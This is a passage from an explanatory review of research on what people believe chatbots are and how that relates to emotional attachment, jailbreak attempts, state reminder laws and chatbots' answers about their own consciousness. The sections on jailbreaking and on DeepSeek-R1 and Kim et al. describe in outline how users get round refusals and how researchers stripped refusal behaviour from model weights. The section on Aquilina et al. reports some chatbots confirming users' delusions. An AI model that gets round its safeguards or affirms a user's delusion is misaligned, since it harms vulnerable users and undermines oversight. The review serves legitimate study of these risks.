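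Someone like Ruth, who went back to a chatbot for comfort on two evenings, would probably appear only in the last row, among the 99.85% without signs of heightened attachment. She would have no reason to join a support group, donate her chats or write a post.

Selection bias makes it especially easy to confuse the share of harmed people who held a belief with the share of believers who come to harm. Suppose that 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 80 million people, sometimes write to it as if it had feelings, and that they include all 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment. A study of the attached users would then find the belief in 100% of cases, even though only 1.5% of the people who wrote this way would be attached.

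In this example the belief would still be a risk factor, because nobody without it became attached. To test whether this holds for real users, researchers would need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If those people also wrote to the chatbot as if it were sentient, the belief would not explain why the 19 participants fared worse. Moore and colleagues have no such comparison group, and they point out that many of their codes also fit ordinary conversations. They want companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases where heavy or worrying use led to no reported harm.

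## Surveys and interviews with people who jailbreak chatbots

The last of the five predictions was that people who imagine a person behind a filter will try to get past the filter. Researchers can't establish intent from chat logs, but they can at least ask people about it in surveys and interviews. The answers suggest that ordinary users attempt jailbreaks fairly often, mostly for everyday reasons, but they provide very little evidence about whether any belief about chatbots makes an attempt more likely.

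### A quarter of regular users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, used Prolific to screen 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and about 36% of respondents used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers invited these regular users to a five-minute survey. After removing people who rushed or failed a quality check, they had 906 participants, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

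People can attempt a jailbreak without thinking of it as one, so the questionnaire described the behaviour instead of using the term. Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who reported a refusal then said whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused at first.

Of the 834 people who answered the first question, 351 (42%) had had a chatbot refuse a request. Of the same 834, 231 (28%) had tried to get round a refusal, about half of them more than once. Those 231 were about a quarter of all 906 participants. If people who used chatbots less than weekly made no attempts, about 9% of UK adults had tried to get round a refusal by mid-2024.

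The 231 people who tried again after a refusal were about two-thirds of those who had met one. Trying again was therefore the usual response, and it can be explained without assuming that these people held unusual theories of chatbots.

However, the question was broad enough to count someone who reworded an innocent request after a misunderstanding. One participant explained that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly". Some of the refusals may have been technical faults, since 47 people said they had noticed the refusal because the chatbot gave an error. But the survey would have missed anyone who expected a refusal and got round it in advance. Chatbots have changed a great deal since 2024, so refusals may now be more or less common.

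### Who tries

In simple comparisons, men were more likely than women to have tried jailbreaking (about 32% versus 16%). People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it, as were the newest and the longest-term users. Age made no clear difference.

Grosse and Ebert then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how well several traits together predict an outcome. They included age, gender, education, skill with technology, skill with chatbots, how long people had used chatbots, and how much they worried about privacy and security. None of these traits predicted jailbreaking (p = 0.3).

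This is hard to reconcile with the twofold difference between men and women. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some traits may have overlapped too much, since people confident with technology also tended to be confident with chatbots. Overlap can hide the separate contributions of two similar traits, but it is less clear why it would hide a large gender difference. The regression is therefore better read as a failure to find reliable predictors than as proof that these traits don't matter.

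Grosse and Ebert also suggest that their questionnaire may have left out the traits that do matter. One could be what people think a chatbot is, which no question covered. The closest question was whether the company uses people's messages to build new versions of the chatbot, and 54% didn't know. The researchers analysed those answers separately from jailbreaking.

### Fun, limits and refused information

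The three motives on the questionnaire were about equally common. Participants could choose more than one, and 103 did.

| Motive | People | Share of all 906 participants | Share of the 231 who had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Exploring what the chatbot can do and where its limits are | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Getting information it had refused to give | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

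None of these motives requires believing in a hidden person. Someone who wants information that a chatbot has refused to give must think the chatbot could supply it, as Ruth did when she asked for a dose, and is often right. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. That seems fair for many of these people, although a playful attempt could still do damage if, for example, a workplace chatbot has access to payroll data.

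For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 experts who tested the limits of LLMs. The interviewees said they did it out of curiosity, for fun, and because they worried about harm. They most often described the model as a fortress, but one who first described an "ethics layer" on top of it corrected himself and said that its makers had "baked" the ethics in.

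Romance is a motive that the British survey didn't list. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined how people use Character.AI for intimate role play. Users complained far more often that the characters were not sexual enough than that they went too far, and some asked on Reddit how to get round the filters. These people may have been emotionally involved with a character, but wanting a love scene to continue doesn't require believing that the character is real.

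Some users seem to have a theory about what is stopping the chatbot. In the Reddit posts about AI romance studied in *Technically Love* (2026), people often blamed shorter or shallower replies on tighter censorship or a change to the model. One asked whether the company had strengthened the filter that month, because previously possible scenes were now disappearing. This user may well have been right, since a vanishing message is much stronger evidence of separate filtering software than a dull reply is.

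### The belief in a removable filter

Lin's list of misconceptions includes the idea of a removable filter, which implies that taking the filter off would restore a neutral original chatbot. People who imagine a person behind the filter would instead expect to find someone like the sentient being that some users in the chat logs believed they had awakened.

This is partly true. Some chatbots do have separate filters, and people can also undo some of the training itself when a model's weights are public. Lin reports that independent groups trained DeepSeek-R1 further on factual answers to political questions it had refused. The resulting versions refused fewer such questions and could still reason well. Other groups got similar results by removing the weights most closely associated with censorship. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial but "partly editable" part of what the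 model had learned.

He still calls the general view a misconception, because safety training changes the model's own weights. The groups that reduced DeepSeek-R1's refusals had to change its weights again, so they made another new version rather than uncovering an earlier one. There was also no neutral model to recover, because the text used in pre-training already contains the norms, biases and omissions of the people who wrote it. Training a model to refuse can also alter its style and which subjects it covers, which would be surprising if the refusals were a separate layer.

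Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, so an ordinary user's jailbreak doesn't remove anything from it. Unless a separate filter produced the refusal, the same weights produced both the refusal and the later answer, and neither is more "real".

When a chatbot refuses and then answers, it looks as if a filter has come off, so each successful jailbreak seems to confirm the user's theory. That belief could lead to overreliance as well as more jailbreaking. If Ruth thinks she has reached the honest chatbot underneath, she may trust the dose in its story more than she would have trusted the same dose in an ordinary reply. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

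### When a refusal sounds like someone else

The closest evidence on how beliefs affect people's reactions to refusals comes from research on mental health support. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used LLMs for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the users had received a refusal while seeking support.

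One user described blunt refusals as "corporate" and "clearly different from the main system". Another disliked gentler refusals even more, because the stock phrases mixed with the voice that was supposed to support her and made it harder to tell what was happening. Both descriptions resemble the filter theory, in which the company intrudes on a supportive chatbot. They may be partly correct, since a stock message can come from separate software. But the company also trains the model to sound warm, so the supportive voice is as much its work as the refusal is.

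People with very different beliefs about chatbots could feel similarly hurt by a refusal. One man who had come to see ChatGPT as a friend was furious when it wouldn't discuss something, and felt he was losing that friend. Another participant saw the chatbot as a tool and knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols", but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online argument.

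Their next steps also varied. The man who saw a friend decided afterwards that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Someone else switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Switching chatbots can achieve the same thing as a jailbreak without any attempt to get past a refusal. Tang and colleagues didn't measure jailbreak attempts, and six interviews with users can't show which reactions are common.

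### Jailbreaking as a way of learning

Trying to get around refusals might also correct people's beliefs about chatbots. ONeill (2025), in *F*ck Around and Find Out*, proposes that such play can teach novices how chatbots work. The idea came partly from watching a student deliberately sabotage a machine-learning robot's training to work out its logic. ONeill plans a workshop in which non-experts will try to jailbreak several chatbots, but the design is at an early stage and there are no results yet.

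The idea is reasonable, because a person who sees a small change of wording turn a refusal into an answer has learned that the chatbot doesn't apply a fixed list of rules. They could also conclude that they had freed the real chatbot. To find out which conclusion people draw, the workshop's organizers would have to test participants' understanding before and after, and compare them with people who had spent the same time using chatbots normally. Grosse and Ebert's finding that jailbreakers rate themselves as more skilled doesn't answer this question, because jailbreaking may have taught them something, or confident people may be more willing to try it.

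### A survey that would test the link

No published study appears to have measured both what people believe a chatbot is and whether they try to jailbreak it. So the prediction that people who believe there is a person behind the filter will try more often is untested.

A related case involves Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), users treated its restrictions as puzzles, and many concluded that it screened requests for keywords and chose their wording accordingly. This theory seems to have shaped how they tried to get past the restrictions, but it may not have affected whether they tried, since they wanted the videos anyway.

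To test the prediction for chatbots, researchers could ask regular users what they think is happening when a chatbot refuses, before mentioning attempts to get around refusals. Participants would rate these explanations: that separate software blocked the answer, that training changed the model, that the chatbot doesn't know, or that something like a person inside wants to answer but isn't allowed to. All participants, including those who had never met a refusal, would then report any attempts in the past month and their reasons.

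The survey would also need to record how much people use chatbots and how often chatbots refuse their requests. Heavy users get more refusals, so if they were also more likely to imagine a person inside the chatbot, that belief would correlate with jailbreaking even if it didn't cause it. But if the belief leads people to ask more forbidden questions, adjusting for refusals would hide part of its effect, so researchers should report results with and without the adjustment.

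Such a survey would have to be large. Suppose 10% of regular users believe there is a person behind the filter, and 35% of them attempt jailbreaks, compared with 25% of the rest. A survey of 906 people would include only about 90 believers and have a roughly even chance of detecting the difference. With 3,000 people, the chance would be above 90%.

Surveying the same people again a few months later would help to show whether the belief or the jailbreak attempts came first, since people might start to believe in a hidden person only after an attempt succeeds. To show that the belief causes the attempts, researchers would still need an experiment that changed the belief in a randomly chosen group.

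## Whether reminders and chatbots' self-descriptions correct false beliefs

When a false belief leads someone to misuse a chatbot, the chatbot or its interface can tell them the truth, but they may not believe it, or may believe it and carry on as before. Suppose that when Ruth asked about ibuprofen, the chatbot had added that it couldn't see anything she wrote in the spring. This would have helped her only if it was accurate, she believed it, and she then mentioned her kidney disease.

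A developer can easily check a chatbot's statement that it isn't human or doesn't store old conversations, but nobody can check a statement about its feelings in the same way. To find out whether users believe a self-description and act on it, researchers have to vary the chatbot's words and compare what people do.

### "I" and "the system"

Some critics object to chatbots using the word "I". The science writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, highlights the view that "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." If the pronoun misleads people, a chatbot that called itself "the system" should seem less human and perhaps less trustworthy.

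Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated LLM that replied either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". When the replies included speech, people thought the system was more human-like and its information more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one of the contexts tested.

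In a later experiment, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the same comparisons with 1,530 American adults from four generations. Speech again made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, while "I" had no overall effect. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less conscious, trustworthy and accurate than older people did, but speech and pronouns affected all four generations in much the same way.

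So changing the pronoun probably wouldn't correct many misconceptions. People have seen so many programs use "I" that they may no longer infer anything from it. Speech had a more consistent effect, though Fang and colleagues' trial linked voices with less dependence.

The 2026 experiment also measured how likely people were to check an answer elsewhere, and the differences between age groups depended on the topic. People aged 58 to 78 were more likely to check information about medication and health disorders, while the youngest group was more likely to check information about cooking.

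### A chatbot called Sam

A chatbot's introduction can affect people even when they don't believe it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues. Each of the 22 participants talked, in random order, to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. The questions covered fairly neutral personal subjects such as health, work and goals.

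People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of thinking and feeling. Yet most suspected that both were chatbots. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that people did not need to believe the introduction for it to change their behaviour.

This fits the theory that people respond to social cues out of habit. If so, correcting participants' beliefs about Sam might have changed little, because most already doubted the introduction. But they may not have been certain, and someone who thinks a research assistant is probably a chatbot may still write a fuller answer in case a person reads it. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since each met both versions.

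Sam did better in some ways, but people rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it. They trusted the two about equally. With only 22 participants, some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Forgetful stranger or familiar companion

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) randomly assigned 127 Americans to one of two versions of a chatbot, which differed in how they described their memory and relationship with the user. One called itself a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, which would help it stay nonjudgemental. The other called itself a "friendly companion" that would remember the conversation and get to know the user.

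Each participant had two short conversations, roughly a day apart. One was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies, films and food. The researchers randomised the order. The table shows participants' average ratings, on a seven-point scale, after the conversation about loneliness.

| Rating | Stranger | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, when loneliness came first | 5.92 | 5.20 |
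| Comfort, when hobbies came first | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Wish to continue, when loneliness came first | 4.73 | 4.66 |
| Wish to continue, when hobbies came first | 4.27 | 5.24 |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant. People were less comfortable when a self-described companion asked about their loneliness straight away, and some found it intrusive. After an easy conversation about hobbies, they were more inclined to keep talking to the companion than to the stranger. Neither description clearly affected how honest people said they had been or how much they wrote.

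In the first session, the two versions differed only in wording, so the wording must explain the difference in comfort, unless that difference arose by chance. In the second session, the companion also displayed the previous day's conversation, so its advantage there may have come partly from this visible memory. The evidence for all of these effects is modest, because the p-values for the significant differences ranged from about 0.016 to 0.036 and Cox and colleagues compared several ratings in several combinations.

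Still, the experiment suggests that users won't necessarily hold back when a chatbot emphasises its distance from them. Some participants liked the stranger because it made them feel anonymous and less judged.

That sense of anonymity rested partly on a misleading statement. The stranger told people it wouldn't remember what they shared, and it did start afresh in the second session. But the researchers logged everything that both groups typed, to fix technical problems and count words, though they didn't read the messages. A participant who took "I won't remember" to mean that nobody would keep a record was therefore mistaken. A self-description can create a false belief even when it is true in a narrow sense.

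### What the reminder laws require

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve American states had passed laws by September 2026 that require companion chatbots to tell users they are not human. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the company to notify users that they are "not communicating with a human". The company must do this at the start of an interaction, but not necessarily more than once a day. If the interaction continues, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

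California's law is narrower for adults. Under California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company must notify them only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Few adults who open an app that advertises AI companions would be misled in this way. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that they are talking to AI, then remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

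The table compares these rules with those in Oregon and Washington, which Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out in detail.

| State | Notice for adults | Notice for minors | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start and every three hours | The same | Now |
| California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Now |
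| Oregon | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | January 2027 |
| Washington | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour | January 2027 |

Other states have chosen similar intervals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring reminders every three hours for everyone, and Idaho and Nebraska as requiring them only for minors. Connecticut, like Washington, requires them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

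Many people will rarely see a reminder that appears every three hours. Participants in the trials by Fang, Kirk and their colleagues typically spent five or ten minutes a day with a chatbot, so in New York they would have seen only the notice at the start. Gluck also points out that California's law doesn't specify how long a pause restarts the three-hour count. A person who returns to a chatbot 20 times a day might see many reminders or none, depending on how the company counts.

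The notices also correct a belief that few people hold, that a human is writing the answers. In the poll that Mishra analysed, far more people believed that the chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes this could read "you are not communicating with a human", agree, and trust the answers as much as before.

### Rules on what the chatbot itself may claim

A notice in the interface may do little if the chatbot contradicts it in the next message. Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. Tobey and colleagues write that several other states forbid chatbots from claiming to be human, but only when the user is a minor.

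New York has since gone much further for minors. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (October 2026) that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers most chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It forbids output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions. It also forbids flattery, deception about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", and output implying a personal relationship with the user.

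These rules would remove several possible causes of attachment at once. If young New Yorkers became less attached to chatbots after January, it could be because they no longer thought chatbots had feelings or because the chatbots had stopped flattering them, and researchers couldn't tell which.

Lecher (2026) reported in September, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that California will also impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots. These limits don't depend on what users believe, so they can work even on a teenager who knows what a chatbot is and wants to keep talking to it.

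### The case for interrupting a conversation

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores made the best argument for reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

Bores's argument fits the many people in Manoli and colleagues' interviews who felt a conversation was real until they stopped to think. A reminder could make them stop and think sooner. It could also briefly interrupt someone engaged in make-believe, perhaps long enough for them to notice how late it is.

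There is also a case for reminders even if they don't change behaviour. The Washington State Legislature listed transparency as an aim in a version of its bill. Someone who can't tell whether they are talking to a person has good reason to want to know, even if they would continue either way. But this justifies a notice at the start much better than one every three hours, since someone who has read it once already has the information.

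### People who confide because it isn't human

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think that repeatedly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could fail or even do harm. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, draws on other people's research and doesn't report a new trial. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, and Campos-Castillo explained it further in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*.

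The strongest part of their argument is that people in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Many of the attached users in Manoli and colleagues' interviews doubted that their chatbot could really feel, and the machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiments did not lower mind attribution.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that a reminder could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work. People also tend to feel closer to those they confide in. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human might therefore reassure users, so that they confide more and become more attached.

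Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole sequence is mixed. The participants who felt comfortable telling a forgetful stranger about their loneliness offer some support, although Cox and colleagues didn't vary whether people thought the stranger was human. Warren-Smith and colleagues did vary this, and people disclosed more to the chatbot introduced as human, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But their questions were fairly neutral, and fear of judgement probably matters more when someone has a secret to tell. It is also unclear why a tenth notice would further reassure someone who already knows that a chatbot isn't human.

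Their third concern is that reminders could distress people who get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Laestadius worries that a reminder could make an isolated user "feel even more alone". One user in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts already felt this way without a reminder, so her case doesn't show how much a reminder would add to the distress.

Their most extreme fear is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person whose final message before dying by suicide expressed this wish. This is a good reason to avoid sending an automatic notice in the middle of a crisis. But we can't tell from one message how often people have such thoughts, or whether a reminder would contribute to them.

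Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to work out when to send them, when to pause them and how to word them. Most users already know they aren't talking to a human, but some hope their companion has feelings. Telling users that it "is unable to feel human emotion" could therefore correct more beliefs than telling them "You are not talking to a human", but it could also cause more distress. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's notice must include the statement about emotion, but the enacted section doesn't require it. The phrase appears in a separate New York State Senate bill.

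### Testing reminders when the laws take effect

Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached to chatbots. The experiments by Cohn, Warren-Smith, Cox and their colleagues don't settle the question, because none tested repeated reminders on people who already used a chatbot for company.

New laws in Oregon and Washington may help show whether regular notices work. The states are neighbours and their laws take effect on the same day, but only Washington will require regular notices for all adults. If dependence among adult users fell in Washington and not in Oregon, that would be some evidence that the notices work, although Washington's law also differs in other ways, including its rules on what chatbots may claim. Gluck suggests that some companies may give everyone the hourly reminders that Washington requires for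 minors. If they did so nationwide, there would be no difference in notices between the two states to study.

A company could run a much better test by randomly assigning adult users to different notices for several weeks. One group might see a notice about what the chatbot is only at the start, another might see it every hour, and a third might see a suggestion to take a break that doesn't mention what the chatbot is. If the hourly notice and the break suggestion worked equally well, the benefit would probably come mainly from the interruption, not the information about the chatbot. The researchers would need to watch closely for distress, especially among isolated users.

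### Company policy on questions about consciousness

Developers also influence self-descriptions through training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In a forum post, *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, Diacoumis says an earlier revision of the Spec had already changed the intended response from outright denial of consciousness to uncertainty. He welcomed the change because he thinks it isn't obvious whether the model is conscious, and that training a system to deny experiences it really had would be seriously wrong.

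A chatbot's answers don't always follow its developer's policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered* reported that OpenAI trained its models to explain how complex the question is, but that they often just answered "no". In March 2026, OpenAI said the Spec was partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

The Decoder also reported that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm and polite, without romantic feelings or a made-up past. OpenAI allowed words such as "think" and "remember" as metaphors that make replies easier to understand. "Remember" is risky because users who take it literally can make a mistake that matters. Ruth could read "I'll remember that" as a promise that ChatGPT will have her kidney disease in its context the next time she uses it.

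If it is an open question whether chatbots are conscious, an uncertain answer is more accurate than a confident one. But an uncertain answer may conflict with New York's new law, which treats chatbots as non-sentient. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it has feelings and the chatbot says it doesn't know, a court might have to decide whether the reply is deceptive.

### Why a model's own answer is weak evidence

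Whichever answer a developer trains a model to give, users learn very little from it about whether the model is conscious. Evidence should change someone's opinion only if it is more likely under one possibility than under the other. For a denial, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(denial if conscious) / P(denial if not conscious)

Suppose training makes a model deny consciousness 95% of the time, whether or not it is conscious. The probability of a denial if the model is conscious, divided by the probability if it isn't, is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so a denial doesn't change the odds that the model is conscious. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to claim that it is conscious.

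Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, showed how easily such answers can change. They altered three small models with public weights in two ways. In one version, they removed the pattern in the model's internal numbers most closely linked to refusing harmful requests. In the other, they added a "consciousness vector", which works like the steering vector in Kirk and colleagues' trial but pushes the model towards agreeing that it is conscious. They then had the models rate, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds, and compared some of the ratings with those of 500 people.

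| What the models rated | Usual model | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness vector added | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own consciousness | 2.31 | 4.61 | 7.17 | Not asked |
| Minds of chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Minds of technological objects | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Minds of animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |

Kim and colleagues built the consciousness vector to raise the models' ratings of their own consciousness, so it isn't surprising that it did. Removing the refusal pattern was more informative, because it doubled the rating even though that pattern concerns harmful requests. This suggests that the usual low rating depends partly on the same training that teaches a model to refuse.

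In the same table, the altered models also rated the minds of technological objects much higher, far above people's ratings. This makes it hard to treat the models' new answers about themselves as proof that the training had been silencing a conscious being, as someone who believes in a person behind a filter might. If those answers revealed a hidden truth, their new answers about technology should too.

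Kim and colleagues set aside whether any model is conscious, and their experiment can't settle it. Coaching a model on what to say about its own consciousness makes its statements worthless as evidence, but the model may still be conscious. The models they altered are also small and old, so the numbers may not apply to today's leading models.

Training chatbots to deny having minds may also have an unwanted effect on what they tell people about animals. Kim and colleagues found that the usual models rated animals' minds well below the human average (4.04 versus 6.25), and they think the training and the low ratings are connected.

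### Replies to users who think the chatbot is sentient

A chatbot's reply to "I know you're alive" may matter more to someone in difficulty than any reminder. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to simulate users and examined such replies. They based 30 fictional users on real reports of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Some of these fictional users thought the AI was sentient or god-like, some were emotionally dependent on it, and others believed they had received a spiritual revelation. Each conversation ran for 16 turns while the simulated user became more distressed.

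Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the simulated user's delusion, at least in part, in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of its turns, and three smaller models did so in between 53% and 61%. When the users were equally distressed but had no delusion, every model's rate stayed below 6%. These percentages combine all three kinds of delusion, so the rate for belief in a sentient AI alone could be higher or lower.

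This is encouraging, given that older chatbots often claimed or implied sentience in the real logs that Moore and colleagues studied. But people can still choose a model that will agree with them, and anyone can download the four models that did worst.

Aquilina and colleagues also tried to improve the replies. Having the models assess the user's distress before answering didn't reduce how often they confirmed delusions. They confirmed delusions less often when they first checked for one and wrote themselves advice on how to respond, but the models that most needed this help were unreliable at spotting delusions.

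A low rate of confirmation doesn't show that users would change their minds. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to hold on to their beliefs, so the study measured the quality of the replies, not their effect. Clinical guidance suggests that flatly contradicting someone may not work either, because it can make them defensive and damage their trust. It recommends taking the person's distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion. If a chatbot answered "I know you're alive" with only "No, I'm not", it would be accurate, but the user might switch to another chatbot.

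### Richard Dawkins and Claude

A careful answer can also fail with someone who is well informed and in no evident difficulty. In *When Claudia met Claudius* (May 2026), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that he had spent about three days talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He named one conversation Claudia and another Claudius, had an overwhelming feeling that both were human, and found it extremely hard not to treat them as friends.

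In the exchange Gleick quotes, Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, and it replied, "I genuinely don't know with any certainty what my inner life is". It added that the conversation had felt engaging, but that it couldn't tell whether this was real pleasure. Dawkins then gave it the text of a novel he was writing. He found its response so subtle and sensitive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

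The answer was reasonably accurate, but it did not make him uncertain too. He could accept it all and still think Claude was conscious, because he took Claude's uncertainty to be ignorance about itself. A flat denial might have failed for the same reason. He based his belief on the quality of the conversation, and seems to have inferred consciousness from competence, which Lin warns against. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth thinks he was wrong, and said of the chatbot that "it's just all talk".

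The answer also combined doubt about having an inner life with a description of the conversation as one the chatbot seemed to "thrive in". Someone inclined to see a mind in the chatbot could easily pay more attention to the description than to the doubt. The reply that finally moved Dawkins was about his own novel. He didn't publish the reply, but Gleick assumes it was full of praise, which few novelists could judge calmly.

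Bores could find some support in Dawkins's account too. Dawkins wrote that while talking to Claude he would "totally forget" that it was a machine, and a reminder is meant to interrupt that state. But he also wrote that when he suspected Claudia might not be conscious, he didn't tell her for fear of hurting her feelings. He may have been joking. If he wasn't, he was acting on the possibility that she could feel even while he doubted it, and a notice that raised more doubts might not have changed how he treated her.

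His is a single, public and probably unusual case, and nobody knows what he would have concluded if Claude had answered differently. These passages also show no clear sign of risky use. Nothing in them suggests that his belief led him to accept a wrong answer, or that he needed the chatbot and couldn't stop using it.
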